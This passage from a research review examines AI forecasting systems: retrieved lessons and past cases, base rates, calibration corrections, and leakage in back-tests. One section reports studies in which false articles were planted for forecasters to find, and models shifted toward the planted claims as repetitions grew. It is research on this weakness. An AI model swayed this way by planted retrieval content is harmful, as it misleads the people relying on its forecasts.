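Before forecasting an American football game between Cincinnati and Pittsburgh in October 2025, the system in *Live-Evo* retrieved a lesson about relying too much on betting odds. ForecastCompass, which learns from all resolved questions and not just the worst forecasts, arrived at nearly the opposite rule for team sports, which is to start from the market's probabilities after removing the bookmaker's margin.

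The football example also shows how information leakage can increase a lesson's weight. Without memory, the model gave Cincinnati a 35% chance. The guideline was to look for information from close to the game date, and one of the model's searches returned the result. The model's explanation mentions a close 33–31 victory, and its forecast for Cincinnati rose to 55%. Cincinnati had won, so the program increased the weights of the retrieved lessons. If date filters sometimes fail, lessons that recommend looking for the latest news will gain weight when they lead the model to answers that a real forecaster could not have seen.

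On 500 Prophet Arena questions over ten weeks, the system lowered GPT-4.1-mini's Brier score from 0.19 to 0.14, an improvement of 20.8% when calculated from the unrounded scores. Three other models improved by only 3.0% to 4.5%. On FutureX, Zhang and colleagues found changes ranging from a 4.4% improvement to a 1.3% deterioration. GPT-4.1-mini was the model that got worse, with its score improving by 10.2% on the easiest questions but worsening by 9.5% on the hardest.

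If the lessons accumulate usefully, the advantage of memory should grow over time, and there is weak evidence that it does. On FutureX with GPT-4o-mini, the average score in weeks 2 to 5 was 0.34 both with and without memory. In weeks 6 to 10, it was 0.28 with memory and 0.30 without.

ForecastCompass halved GPT-5-mini's Brier score on Prophet Arena, while Live-Evo improved it by 4.5%. The two studies covered different weeks and gave the model different information. In the ForecastCompass study, Chang and colleagues stopped the model's searches a week before each question resolved, whereas in the Live-Evo study, Zhang and colleagues let it search until the question closed. Lessons about which factors matter may help more when the model lacks the latest news.

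### Replaying how similar events came about

Tang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *AnRe*, use whole past events. Their data are *temporal knowledge graphs*, large collections of dated political events in a fixed form: who did what to whom, and when. The forecaster has to fill in a missing name, for example the country with which Canada will sign an agreement next. AnRe works without any training:

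1. The program computes an embedding for every country, person and organisation and groups similar ones together.
2. It looks for past events in which a member of Canada's group signed an agreement, and picks those most similar to the question. One might be Russia's agreement with Belarus.
3. It collects what happened before that agreement, including the latest events and a selection of older ones that the language model considers helpful.
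4. The language model reads this history together with the known result and writes an explanation of how one led to the other.
5. The model reads these explanations along with Canada's own recent history, and ranks the possible partners.

The selection in the third step becomes stricter for older events. On each past date, the model distributes a total probability of 1 over the events according to how helpful they seem, and the program keeps an event if its share is at least

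c = 1/F + (1 − 1/F)(Δt/T)^α

F is the number of events on that date, Δt is how long ago they happened, T is the length of the whole record, and α controls how quickly the required share rises with age. With five events on a date and α equal to 1, a very recent event needs a share of about 20%, and one from halfway back in the record needs 60%.

Of the systems in this section, AnRe comes closest to reasoning from a similar past case. It retrieves a past event, reconstructs the path to its outcome and applies the same reasoning to the event it is forecasting. On four datasets, it beat earlier language-model methods, and it did better than trained networks on most measures. Removing the replay step made its results worse.

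The evidence has several weaknesses as a guide to forecasting. The tests use 200 randomly chosen events per dataset, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points for each run. Tang and colleagues score how often the right answer is among the top one, three or ten candidates, which doesn't test whether the probabilities the program calculates for each candidate are calibrated. Three of the datasets cover events between 2005 and 2018, while the language models date from around 2024, so their training data may include the outcomes. This possible advantage affects comparisons with trained networks more than comparisons among methods that use the same language models, because those methods share it.

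AnRe only considers a past event if the record contains at least 300 earlier events involving the same country or person, which favours countries and people that the news covers heavily. It chooses the answer from names that appear with the target in some earlier event of any kind, so it cannot forecast the first recorded contact between two countries. Because the model writes each explanation after seeing the outcome, it may also describe a chance event as though it had been inevitable.

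Tang and colleagues compare replayed analogues with other ways of presenting history to a language model. A simpler method would be to forecast from how often similar countries signed agreements with each kind of partner. Comparing the two approaches would show whether the explanations add anything to these pooled frequencies.

### Notes on the question being forecast

*Forecast-Dojo* replays 230 resolved events from Polymarket, a prediction market, and has an agent forecast each one on several dates. Between dates the agent can keep a notebook with its current assessment, the evidence for it and any open questions. The notebook covers only the event being forecast, so this memory contains no past cases.

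The notebook improved the Brier score of six of the 12 models and worsened that of the other six. Some of the improvements came from fewer unusable answers rather than better judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, but its share of unusable answers also fell from 4.49% to 0.53%. On the forecasts where both versions gave a usable answer, the notebook made Sol's score worse by 0.001. The clearer benefit was a lower cost per forecast, which fell by between 8% and 33% among the five proprietary models, with a median of 24%, because the agents did not have to repeat earlier research.

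*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can store both evidence about a particular question and general lessons from resolved questions. The agents forecast 330 questions over a simulated period from late December 2025 to late March 2026. News arrives day by day, and as questions resolve, the agents see the answers and their own scores.

When Goel and colleagues removed the agents' memory, all three models they tested did worse. The experiment removed notes and lessons together, so it can't show which helped, but the researchers' reading of the agents' records suggests that both did. For instance, when a search returned weak or outdated evidence, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier forecast, while agents without them reasoned from scratch and changed their forecasts too much.

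Memory also hurt some runs. Agents sometimes treated lessons and explanations they had written earlier as established facts, and then made overconfident mistakes. Earlier forecasts also misled them. When Goel and colleagues started all the agents from the weakest model's forecasts, none recovered enough to match the score for making no forecast, even though the agents could see that their scores were negative.

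GPT-5.5's top answer was correct on 24.8% of questions when it followed the news through the simulation, and on 31.2% when Goel and colleagues asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer became known. In the second setup, it had no earlier forecast to influence its answer, but it also handled only one question at a time, so the old forecasts don't account for the whole difference.

A company that stores lessons from past strikes could guard against this by keeping each lesson with the cases it came from. For example, a rule that mediated strikes end early is easier to question when readers can see that it is based on three strikes.

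### Similar questions and live prices

Evidence from practice comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs a tournament for bots and surveyed their makers after the spring 2026 season. It compared the answers with each bot's average peer score, which is positive if the bot's forecasts were better than those of the other participants. The correlations cover the bots that had forecast at least 100 questions, and 41 makers answered the items on strategy:

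| Strategy | Correlation with score | p-value | After correction for 33 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 | 0.323 |
| Estimates base rates explicitly | +0.02 | 0.907 | 0.958 |

The correction matters because Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots. Four features, including checking similar questions, had p-values of 0.039 or less. Chance alone would produce about 1.3 such results among 33 features, which is about a third of the four found, hence the corrected value of 0.323. Bots whose makers spent more hours on development also scored higher (correlation 0.32), and those makers may simply have added more features.

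With 41 bots, the 95% interval for the correlation with similar questions runs from about 0.04 to 0.59, and the interval for base rates runs from about −0.29 to 0.33. The survey results therefore don't establish that base rates are useless, because the sample is too small to detect a small benefit. The experiment with prompts that ask for base rates had the same limitation. Answers to the base-rate item also depend on what each bot maker counts as estimating a base rate "in a rigorous way".

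Even if the correlation with similar questions is real, it may have little to do with past cases. The survey item covers Metaculus questions and prediction markets without distinguishing resolved ones from open ones. An open market on the same event reflects the current opinion of many people who have read the same news. If a question asks whether a strike will end by 14 June and the market probability is 62%, a bot can answer 62% without any information about strikes. The builders whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed often did this when they wanted a base rate.

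Copying the crowd's forecast is usually a strong strategy. A bot that did this would have beaten the system in the test by Halawi and colleagues. In *Forecast-Dojo*, where the agents never see market prices, the market scored 0.498 and the best agent 0.546.

A forecaster can also start from a related market's estimate and adjust it. If the market gives the strike an 80% chance of ending by 30 June, the chance that it ends by 14 June can't be higher than 80%, and records of how long past strikes lasted would help to estimate how much lower it is. This would combine current opinion with past cases, but the survey can't distinguish it from plain copying.

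The same doubt applies to the lessons in ForecastCompass. Prophet Arena takes its questions from prediction markets, and the sports memory tells the model to start from market probabilities. Part of the fall in Brier score from 0.150 to 0.075 may therefore come from learning to look up market prices. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues include a baseline that copies the market, so their results can't show how much of the gain would remain without market prices.

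## What retrieved cases do to calibration

Retrieved cases often make a forecaster overconfident. Ten similar labor strikes look like strong evidence, but they may all have ended for the same reason, or under a law that no longer applies. News can mislead in the same way when many articles repeat one dramatic story. The forecaster then moves its probabilities closer to 0% or 100% without becoming more accurate.

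### Ten cases that count as 2.7

Suppose the company's ten strikes all belonged to one national wave, and most ended when the government made every union the same offer. The outcomes are then correlated, and the ten strikes contain less information than ten unrelated ones. If any two of k cases have outcomes with correlation r, then:

effective number of cases = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If a single outcome has variance v, the average of k independent outcomes has variance v/k. If each pair of outcomes has positive correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, the same as for a smaller number of independent cases.

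With a correlation r of 0.3, ten cases count as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent cases. A hundred count as 3.3, and the total can never exceed 1/r, however many cases are added. Adding cases from an unrelated wave helps more, because ten strikes split evenly between two unrelated waves count as 4.5.

A correlation of 0.3 within a wave is not extreme. It arises if the chance of an early end averages 70% across waves, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, because 0.25²/(0.7 × 0.3) is about 0.30.

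The pooled forecast is still 70%, but its standard error is about 28 points instead of 14. To allow for this, the company can shrink the forecast further towards the broader base rate. Treating the ten strikes as independent and adding ten pseudo-cases at 50% gave a forecast of 60%. Counting the strikes as 2.7 independent ones gives (0.7 × 2.7 + 5)/(2.7 + 10), or 54%.

This correction is right only if the new strike is outside the wave. If it belongs to the same wave, the government's offer applies to it too, and the ten strikes are better evidence than ten unrelated ones would be.

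The same problem affects forecasters that update on news. Suppose ten reports each double the odds that a strike will end in time. Starting from 50%, ten independent reports would raise the probability to 99.9%. If the reports have a correlation of 0.3, they count as about 2.7 independent reports and raise it to only 87%.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a discount of this kind on 80 ForecastBench questions. After each search, a language model rated how typical the results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. The program turned the two ratings into a change in the log-odds and multiplied the total change by a factor α. If every search gave independent evidence and the ratings were accurate, the best α would be 1. In eight versions of the test, the best α was between 0 and 0.35. For ten equally correlated pieces of evidence, an α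 of 0.35 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, but crude ratings would also lower the best α.

Even with α chosen in hindsight, the best version had a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting estimates alone and 0.088 for a system in which the language model revised its own probability after each search.

### When old frequencies stop holding

Suppose a new labour law lowers the chance that a strike ends early from 70% to 50%, and the company has 100 strikes on file from before the law. Their base rate is precise, but it is now 20 points too high. Adding more old strikes would make the company more confident in that rate without correcting it.

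Discarding the old strikes can make the estimate worse while there are few new ones. With six strikes under the new law, pooling all 106 gives an expected squared error of 0.038 in the estimated probability, compared with 0.042 for the six alone. From the seventh new strike onwards, the company does better without the old ones. If the law had lowered the chance by only 10 points, the company would need 33 new strikes to do better without the old ones. The company doesn't know the size of the change in advance, so a reasonable compromise is to give older cases less weight. Forecasts for 2021 that relied on decades of low inflation went wrong because conditions had changed.

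For an AI forecaster, a new source of questions can change the base rate, as a new law can. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used 300 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi, and the answer was yes for 40% of them. It was yes for 22% of the questions in a 2025 Metaculus tournament that Murphy used, and for 15% of the 500 in *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026). A forecaster that learned its base rate on Kalshi would expect far too many yes answers in the other two.

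### News that made forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four language models 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts from before each question's creation date. The table averages their results over the four models, with lower numbers better:

| Category | Brier score, no news | Brier score, news | ECE, no news | ECE, news |
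|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.318 | 0.240 | 0.328 | 0.253 |
| Finance | 0.313 | 0.285 | 0.268 | 0.235 |
| Politics | 0.270 | 0.265 | 0.283 | 0.255 |
| Geopolitics | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.255 | 0.328 |
| Technology | 0.295 | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.398 |
| Entertainment | 0.270 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.303 |
| All | 0.285 | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.295 |

News slightly improved the average Brier score and slightly worsened calibration. The differences between categories could easily be due to chance, since each category has only 25 questions and chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.2 in a sample that small.

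The scoring must also have treated some of GPT-4.1's numbers as the probability of yes when they were its confidence in its own answer. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. A forecaster on the right side of 50% for 88% of questions can score no worse than 0.34.

In one example, a model had to forecast whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, it gave this a 34% chance, because few trading days remained and the index had struggled to pass 6,000. After reading about record highs and analysts' targets of 6,100, it raised the chance to 54%, but the index fell short. In another, a model switched to expecting tariffs on China above 150% after reading headlines that an increase was likely, though the question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline.

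A third question was whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer from a correct yes to no. Surface similarity caused this error too, though the search was for news rather than past cases.

In a larger test, Lu and Zhang gave 500 questions to the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with and without articles from an archive of 17.4 million. Retrieval slightly improved the model's ranking of the questions. Given a random event that happened and a random one that did not, the model assigned the first a higher probability 72.2% of the time with retrieval and 70.7% without. But retrieval worsened the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250 and ECE from 0.183 to 0.343. In terms of Murphy's 1973 decomposition, retrieval made reliability much worse and probably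 improved resolution a little.

The model's probabilities rose with the number of articles the search kept, averaging 20% with none and 46% with three to five, though only 15% of the events happened. A prompt that stressed base rates, combined with a stricter filter that kept at most five articles, lowered the Brier score to 0.184, still worse than the 0.127 that always forecasting 15% would have scored.

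*The Corroboration Illusion* mainly studies what happens when someone publishes false articles for a forecaster to find. The models' forecasts moved towards the false claim, and moved further when more articles repeated it. The publisher's name made no difference. Ten articles that repeat one person's claim have a correlation of 1, so they provide only as much evidence as one article, but the models treated each as further confirmation.

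Forecasting from each article separately and taking the median lowered the Brier score of the ordinary forecasts to 0.222. It also limited the damage from false articles when they were a minority. A forecaster could go further by tracing reports to their original source and counting each source once.

These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Stronger models may be better at discounting repetition, but that needs a separate test.

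### How calibrated models were without help

Nel's benchmark, KalshiBench, measured calibration without search or statistical correction. Five leading models from late 2025 forecast its 300 Kalshi questions, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and only Claude had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%.

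Most of these figures probably overstate the problem. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then the model's confidence that the correct answer was yes. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. If its numbers were probabilities of yes, they would have favored the correct answer about 40% of the time, but its yes-or-no answers were right 65.3% of the time. It probably gave its confidence in its own answer, as GPT-4.1 seems to have done in Karkar and Chopra's study. If so, the scoring counted a correct and confident "no" as a confident mistake.

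Comparing each model's confidence in its answer with its accuracy avoids most of this problem:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

All five were overconfident by 4 to 16 points. Nel concludes that extended reasoning made GPT-5.2's calibration worse, but the scoring problem could explain much of that result.

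Newer systems with search have lower calibration errors, though on different questions. GPT-5-mini's ECE on Prophet Arena fell below 0.08 with ForecastCompass's lessons. Murphy's system had an ECE of 0.083 on 154 outcomes, about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance on that many. Detecting the remaining miscalibration would take a much larger test.

### Platt scaling

The simplest repair is to correct the probabilities after the forecaster has produced them. *Platt scaling*, which John Platt published in 1999, stretches or compresses all the log-odds by one factor and shifts them by a constant:

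log-odds of new forecast = a × log-odds of old forecast + b

The analyst chooses a and b to fit a set of past forecasts and their outcomes. A slope a below 1 moves forecasts towards 50% and corrects overconfidence. A slope above 1 moves them away from 50%, which is called *extremising*. The constant b raises or lowers every forecast, which helps when, for instance, events of some kind happen less often than the forecaster expects.

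If events that a forecaster puts at 90% happen 75% of the time, a slope of 0.5 corrects the error. The odds at 90% are 9 to 1, and halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. With b = 0, two slopes have these effects:

| Original forecast | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 67% |
| 75% | 63% | 87% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% |

A slope of 1.73 would be wrong for the overconfident forecaster because it would raise a 90% forecast to 98%, further from the true 75%.

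Platt scaling never changes the order of the forecasts as long as a is positive, so it could have repaired the calibration of Lu and Zhang's small model while keeping the slightly better ranking that retrieval gave it. They did not test this.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents research a question independently and a supervisor agent searches again to settle their disagreements. A final step applies Platt scaling with a slope of √3, or about 1.73.

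They found that language models hedge too much, which is the opposite of Nel's result. In one example, a model estimated the chance that a 14-year-old swimming world record would last a little longer. Its reasoning implied a probability above 99%, but it lowered its answer to 97% to allow for unexpected events.

Both findings can be right, because the systems differ. Nel's models answered once, without search, while the AIA Forecaster combines ten searching agents. Averaging moves forecasts towards 50%. If half the agents find a decisive article and forecast 90%, while the others miss it and forecast 50%, the average is 70%, though someone who had read everything would say 90%. The right slope therefore depends on the whole system, not only on the language model.

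Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions. *Isotonic regression*, the more flexible alternative in the table, fits any curve that never falls:

| Source of the correction | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slope of √3 | 0.1076 | not applicable |
| Fitted on the other questions in the same benchmark | 0.1071 | 0.1097 |
| Fitted on questions from Halawi and colleagues | 0.1104 | 0.1134 |

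The score without correction was 0.1140. A Platt correction learned on the other collection kept only about half the gain of one learned on the same benchmark, and isotonic regression kept very little. Changing the questions therefore affects the correction as well as the base rates.

The fixed slope of √3 comes from a theoretical paper on combining forecasts, so it needed no past forecasts. It still achieved 93% of the gain from fitting the slope on the same benchmark. The evidence that models hedge did matter, because it justified extremising forecasts instead of moving them towards 50%.

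The correction may account for slightly less of the improvement than the table suggests. The uncorrected score of 0.1140 matches that of a plain average of the ten agents, and the corrected score of 0.1076 matches that of the complete system. Part of the difference may therefore come from the supervisor, which alone lowered the score to 0.1125.

With the correction, the system did about as well as expert human forecasters, who scored 0.1110. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The experts' forecasts also improve when extremised, with a best slope of 1.72.

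### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), uses past frequencies at several points. A language model takes up to ten steps, mostly searches. At each step it updates a short record with its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. For questions from prediction markets, it also receives the market price. For questions about data series, it can receive a base rate for that type of question, such as 99% for whether a swimming record will stand or 42% for whether a US economic series will rise.

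The system forecasts each question five times and combines the runs. Murphy tested a form of shrinkage that pulls the average harder when the runs disagree:

log-odds of forecast = μ + α(average log-odds of the runs − μ)

α = max(f, 1 − cσ)

μ is the log-odds of the base rate or market price, or 0 if there is neither, and σ is the standard deviation of the runs' log-odds. The analyst chooses c, which sets how much disagreement between runs lowers α, and f, the lowest value α can take. If the runs average 80%, σ is 1.5, c is 0.2 and the base rate is 42%, then α is 0.7 and the forecast falls to 71%.

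The last step is Platt scaling with an extra constant for each source of questions, so the correction can differ if the model is overconfident about one prediction market and underconfident about temperatures. A penalty on large constants keeps sources with few resolved questions close to the shared correction, which is another form of shrinkage.

Murphy tested these parts on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, half from markets and half about data series. The results use the *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50:

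| Part of the system | Effect on the Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Running record, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.0 |
| Running record, Gemini 3 Flash | +2.0 |
| Running record, GPT-5.4 | −0.4 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Base rates in the prompt | negligible |
| Shrinkage when runs disagree | none; the best setting was no shrinkage |
| Recalibration by source | no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The statistical corrections therefore added little to a strong model. In preliminary tests with a different model, Kimi K2.5, recalibration by source raised the index by about 1.0 point when the model was given market prices and 1.8 when it was not. A forecaster that starts from a good price has less miscalibration to correct.

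Base rates did much better when used directly as forecasts. A baseline with no language model, which repeats the market price or the base rate for the question type, had a Brier score of 0.104, compared with 0.083 for BLF. Three other leading AI systems scored between 0.096 and 0.108, and none was significantly better than the baseline. Murphy's account is unclear on whether the base rates came only from earlier questions, so the baseline may have benefited somewhat from hindsight.

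For temperature questions, the system skips the language model and pools the outcomes of nearest neighbours instead, because the model handled seasonal data badly.

The tests also contain correlated cases. The 200 questions about data series produced 591 outcomes, because most resolve on several dates. Murphy treats these outcomes as separate events when comparing BLF with other systems. If the outcomes of one question have a correlation of 0.5, the 591 are equivalent to about 300 independent outcomes, and BLF's advantage is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

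### Recalibration as a form of pooling

Calibrating on past forecasts pools resolved questions. The reference class for a new 90% forecast is every earlier question that the forecaster put at about 90%, and the corrected forecast is the share of those that came true. The analog ensemble does the same with past weather forecasts. Platt scaling replaces the separate counts with a smooth curve, so forecasts of 80% and 95% also help correct a 90% forecast. Adding a constant for each source narrows the reference class to questions of a similar kind.

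This kind of pooling draws on far more cases. A company with ten dock strikes on file may have 500 resolved forecasts on other subjects, all of which can help to estimate a and b. The method assumes that a 90% forecast about a strike is wrong about as often as a 90% forecast about an election. It also fails when the company replaces the language model. A slope of 0.5 estimated from an overconfident model's forecasts would turn an underconfident new model's 60% into 55%, even if the event has an 85% chance.

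Recalibration probably provides most of the improvement in reliability that individual analogues could offer, with much less work. But it adds little resolution, because it gives cases with the same original forecast the same new probability. If two strikes are both given 70%, a good analogue might show that one of them will drag on.

The available comparisons suggest that both retrieval and correction matter. For the AIA Forecaster, search lowered the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114, and correction then lowered it by about three quarters as much. In the test of CHAIN, the best simple recalibration achieved about a third of the full system's improvement. CHAIN retrieves causal claims and the AIA Forecaster retrieves news, so neither result measures the value of retrieving similar past cases.

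To measure that value, researchers would have to recalibrate a forecaster on its resolved questions and score it, then add retrieved cases, recalibrate and score it again. The difference between the two scores would be what the cases add beyond a general correction. Neither ForecastCompass nor Live-Evo includes a recalibrated baseline without retrieved cases.

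## What retrieved cases add to trust in AI forecasters

Past cases can be useful even when they add little accuracy, because a user can check them. A bare forecast of 70% gives the shipping company nothing to examine until the strike ends, and one outcome can't show whether 70% was right. Suppose the forecaster also lists ten past strikes, seven of which ended within 14 days. The company can then ask:

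1. Did each strike take place, and did it end when the forecaster says it did?
2. Is each strike comparable with the new one?
3. Did the forecaster leave out other comparable strikes?
4. Does 70% follow from the list?

### Checking a list of cases

Timelines written by AI can contain many errors. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) had language models write timelines of the events behind known outcomes, then paid people to check 492 entries. The checkers accepted 68%, rejected 23% as factually wrong and left 9% undecided. Of the rejected entries, 60 cited a source that did not support the event, 27 had the wrong date, and 26 described events that the checkers could not confirm had happened as described.

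At that error rate, a list of ten strikes would contain two or three mistakes on average and have about a 7% chance of containing none. A wrong date can skew the count as much as an invented strike, since a 16-day strike may be counted among those that ended within 14 days. Old, well-documented strikes may be easier to get right than the recent news events in these timelines.

The company needs details of each case to judge whether it is comparable, especially since language models often accept spurious analogies. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) describes a forecast of whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new national strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. They were already on a two-week warning strike, which had started too early to count. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 72% chance,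 partly because most recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones. The only example it named was the 2022 strike. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December.

The agent's claim about past strikes may well be true, but the question also depended on timing. A stronger forecasting system put the probability at 30%. Its explanation was that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike and that universities close for Christmas. A list of past warning strikes, with the number of weeks before the next walkout, would have shown the user how long the union usually waits, which the agent had missed.

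Omitted cases are harder to spot. Suppose 40 comparable strikes are on record and 20 of them ended in time. A forecaster could support any probability from 0% to 100% by choosing which ten to list, and every strike on the list would be real and comparable. The company can guard against this by asking for the rule that produced the list and applying it to a full register of strikes.

A web search is a poor substitute for such a rule, because the results depend on the search service. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) sent the same initial queries about 150 prediction-market questions to four commercial search services every two days. Four out of five pages appeared in only one service's results. When the model Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from each service's results, its Brier score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255. This 0.043 spread is larger than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst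 of four models reading the same results. Most of the spread came from one service, Serper, while scores with the other three were within 0.006 of each other.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show whether a probability follows from the evidence. If seven of ten retrieved cases ended in a strike, they imply a probability of 70%, or somewhat less after shrinkage, so a forecaster that gives 90% should explain the difference to the user. One question in Tao and colleagues' study asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three of them gave the event a chance of 43% to 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

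### Do the cited cases produce the forecast?

A program that counts nearest neighbours calculates its forecast from the cases it lists, so the list fully explains the number. A language model writes an explanation alongside its probability, but the cases it mentions may have had little influence on that probability.

The company can test whether the forecast depends on the listed cases by changing them and asking again. With ten strikes, seven of which ended early, and ten pseudo-cases at 50%, the forecast should be 60%. If the company changes four of the early endings to late ones, the forecast should fall to 40%. It should move less if the model also has news about the new strike, but if it doesn't move at all, the cases were not the reason for the model's answer.

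Lu and Zhang's experiments with false articles were a test of this kind, and the models' forecasts moved towards the planted claims. This shows that retrieved text can change a forecast, but not that a model's explanation identifies the text that changed it. In the Nigerian example, the agent noted in its working that the union would meet again before deciding on an indefinite strike, but left this out of its final reasoning, so a user who saw only the explanation would not have known that the agent had read about the meeting.

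Chi and colleagues measured the quality of the sources that forecasters cite. In their tests, a model forecasts as of a past date and can search only earlier articles. It submits a probability, its sources and, in some versions, a graph of the events it identifies as important and how they affect one another. Chi and colleagues score each part separately. A source counts as relevant if it also appears in a collection that another AI system assembled after the outcome was known.

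The table shows the share of relevant sources, averaged over six models:

| Version | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and graph | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and graph, one day before the outcome | 70.1% | 64.8% |

With search alone, correct and incorrect forecasts had almost equally good sources, so a user could not have told them apart by checking the citations. The difference in source quality was larger when the models also drew a graph, though for one of the six, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the incorrect forecasts had slightly better sources. The measure may also favour correct forecasts, because the system assembles the collection to explain a known outcome and may select articles that pointed towards that outcome.

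Drawing the graph did not make the forecasts more accurate. The models were right 58.7% of the time without search or a graph, 68.8% with search alone, and 64.4% with search and a graph. The sources and events in these tests are about the target itself, so the results don't show whether citing past cases would do better.

Some AI forecasters already publish their reasoning. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts explanations from three of them next to human experts' forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with one of the three companies, argues that AI's main advantage is the time it can spend on explicit base rates and detailed analysis. For one question, the company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville also points out that decision makers need to know why an event is likely and what would change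 its chances.

Showing users similar past cases may not improve their decisions, because plausible cases could persuade them to accept a bad forecast as easily as a good one. Since a general rise in trust could be harmful, an experiment would have to measure separately how often people accept good forecasts and how often they reject bad ones.

### Why back-tests flatter

A test on old questions, called a back-test, can make a forecaster look much better than it is.

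The answer may already be in the model's training data. In tests by Chi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of 120 questions correctly without search. Its accuracy was 52.7% on the 55 questions that opened after its training data ended. With so few questions in that group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

Searches can also return pages that contain the answer, despite date filters. Tao and colleagues tested such filters on 60 questions by repeating their original searches after the outcomes were known. They then had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from the results, and a second model, which knew the outcomes, check whether the pages gave them away:

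| Pages | Questions given away | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, repeated with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, repeated with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

Most of the 10% for the saved pages comes from facts that were already public and mistakes by the checking model. The filters fail because dates on web pages are unreliable. For example, a website may rewrite a match preview as a report of the result but keep the original date. Only 37% of the pages that Tao and colleagues collected had a date, and Exa's filter let undated pages through.

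The drop from 0.224 to 0.080 is nearly three times as large as CHAIN's improvement over unaided language models. A back-test with a leaky search could therefore make a useless method look like a large improvement.

Leakage should be easier to prevent for past cases than for news, because a program can check from the record that a case ended before the forecast date, such as a strike that ended in 2015 when the forecast date is in 2025. Hindsight can still get in if whoever builds the case base today chooses or describes cases in ways that fit what happened later, or if researchers tune the method after seeing the outcomes, as in the tests of EST.

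Tao and colleagues avoid leakage by saving search results while the questions are still open and replaying them later. They also tested different kinds of memory, which held notes on the question being forecast rather than past cases. With notes, Gemini's average Brier score was 0.228, compared with 0.237 without memory, and its forecasts changed less from one date to the next. As in *FutureSim*, notes could also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank raised interest rates, all four models kept noting that inflation was softening and lowered their forecasts of a rise, while the market's forecast went up.

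On the saved evidence, the four models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, and the market scored 0.176. The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market but had about half the market's resolution, so it was much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

### Separating research from judgement

A forecaster can fail because it didn't find the right evidence or because it misjudged what it found. Tao and colleagues had a language model examine the cases where the forecasters did much worse than the market. The model attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecasters never saw as to misreading the evidence they had.

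Liptay and colleagues separate the two more directly with a benchmark called Bench to the Future 2. It has 1,417 questions from October to December 2025, each with about 10,000 web pages saved in advance. Agents can search only these pages, so researchers can rerun a test under the same conditions. In one version, each agent did its own research. In the other, the model received research summaries prepared earlier and could not search. The table shows the Brier scores:

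| Model | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude Opus 4.6 forecast best when it did its own research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at judging the supplied summaries. Claude's lead therefore came from finding evidence. With a longer prompt that included forecasting advice, Gemini scored 0.129 on the supplied research, so the prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of model.

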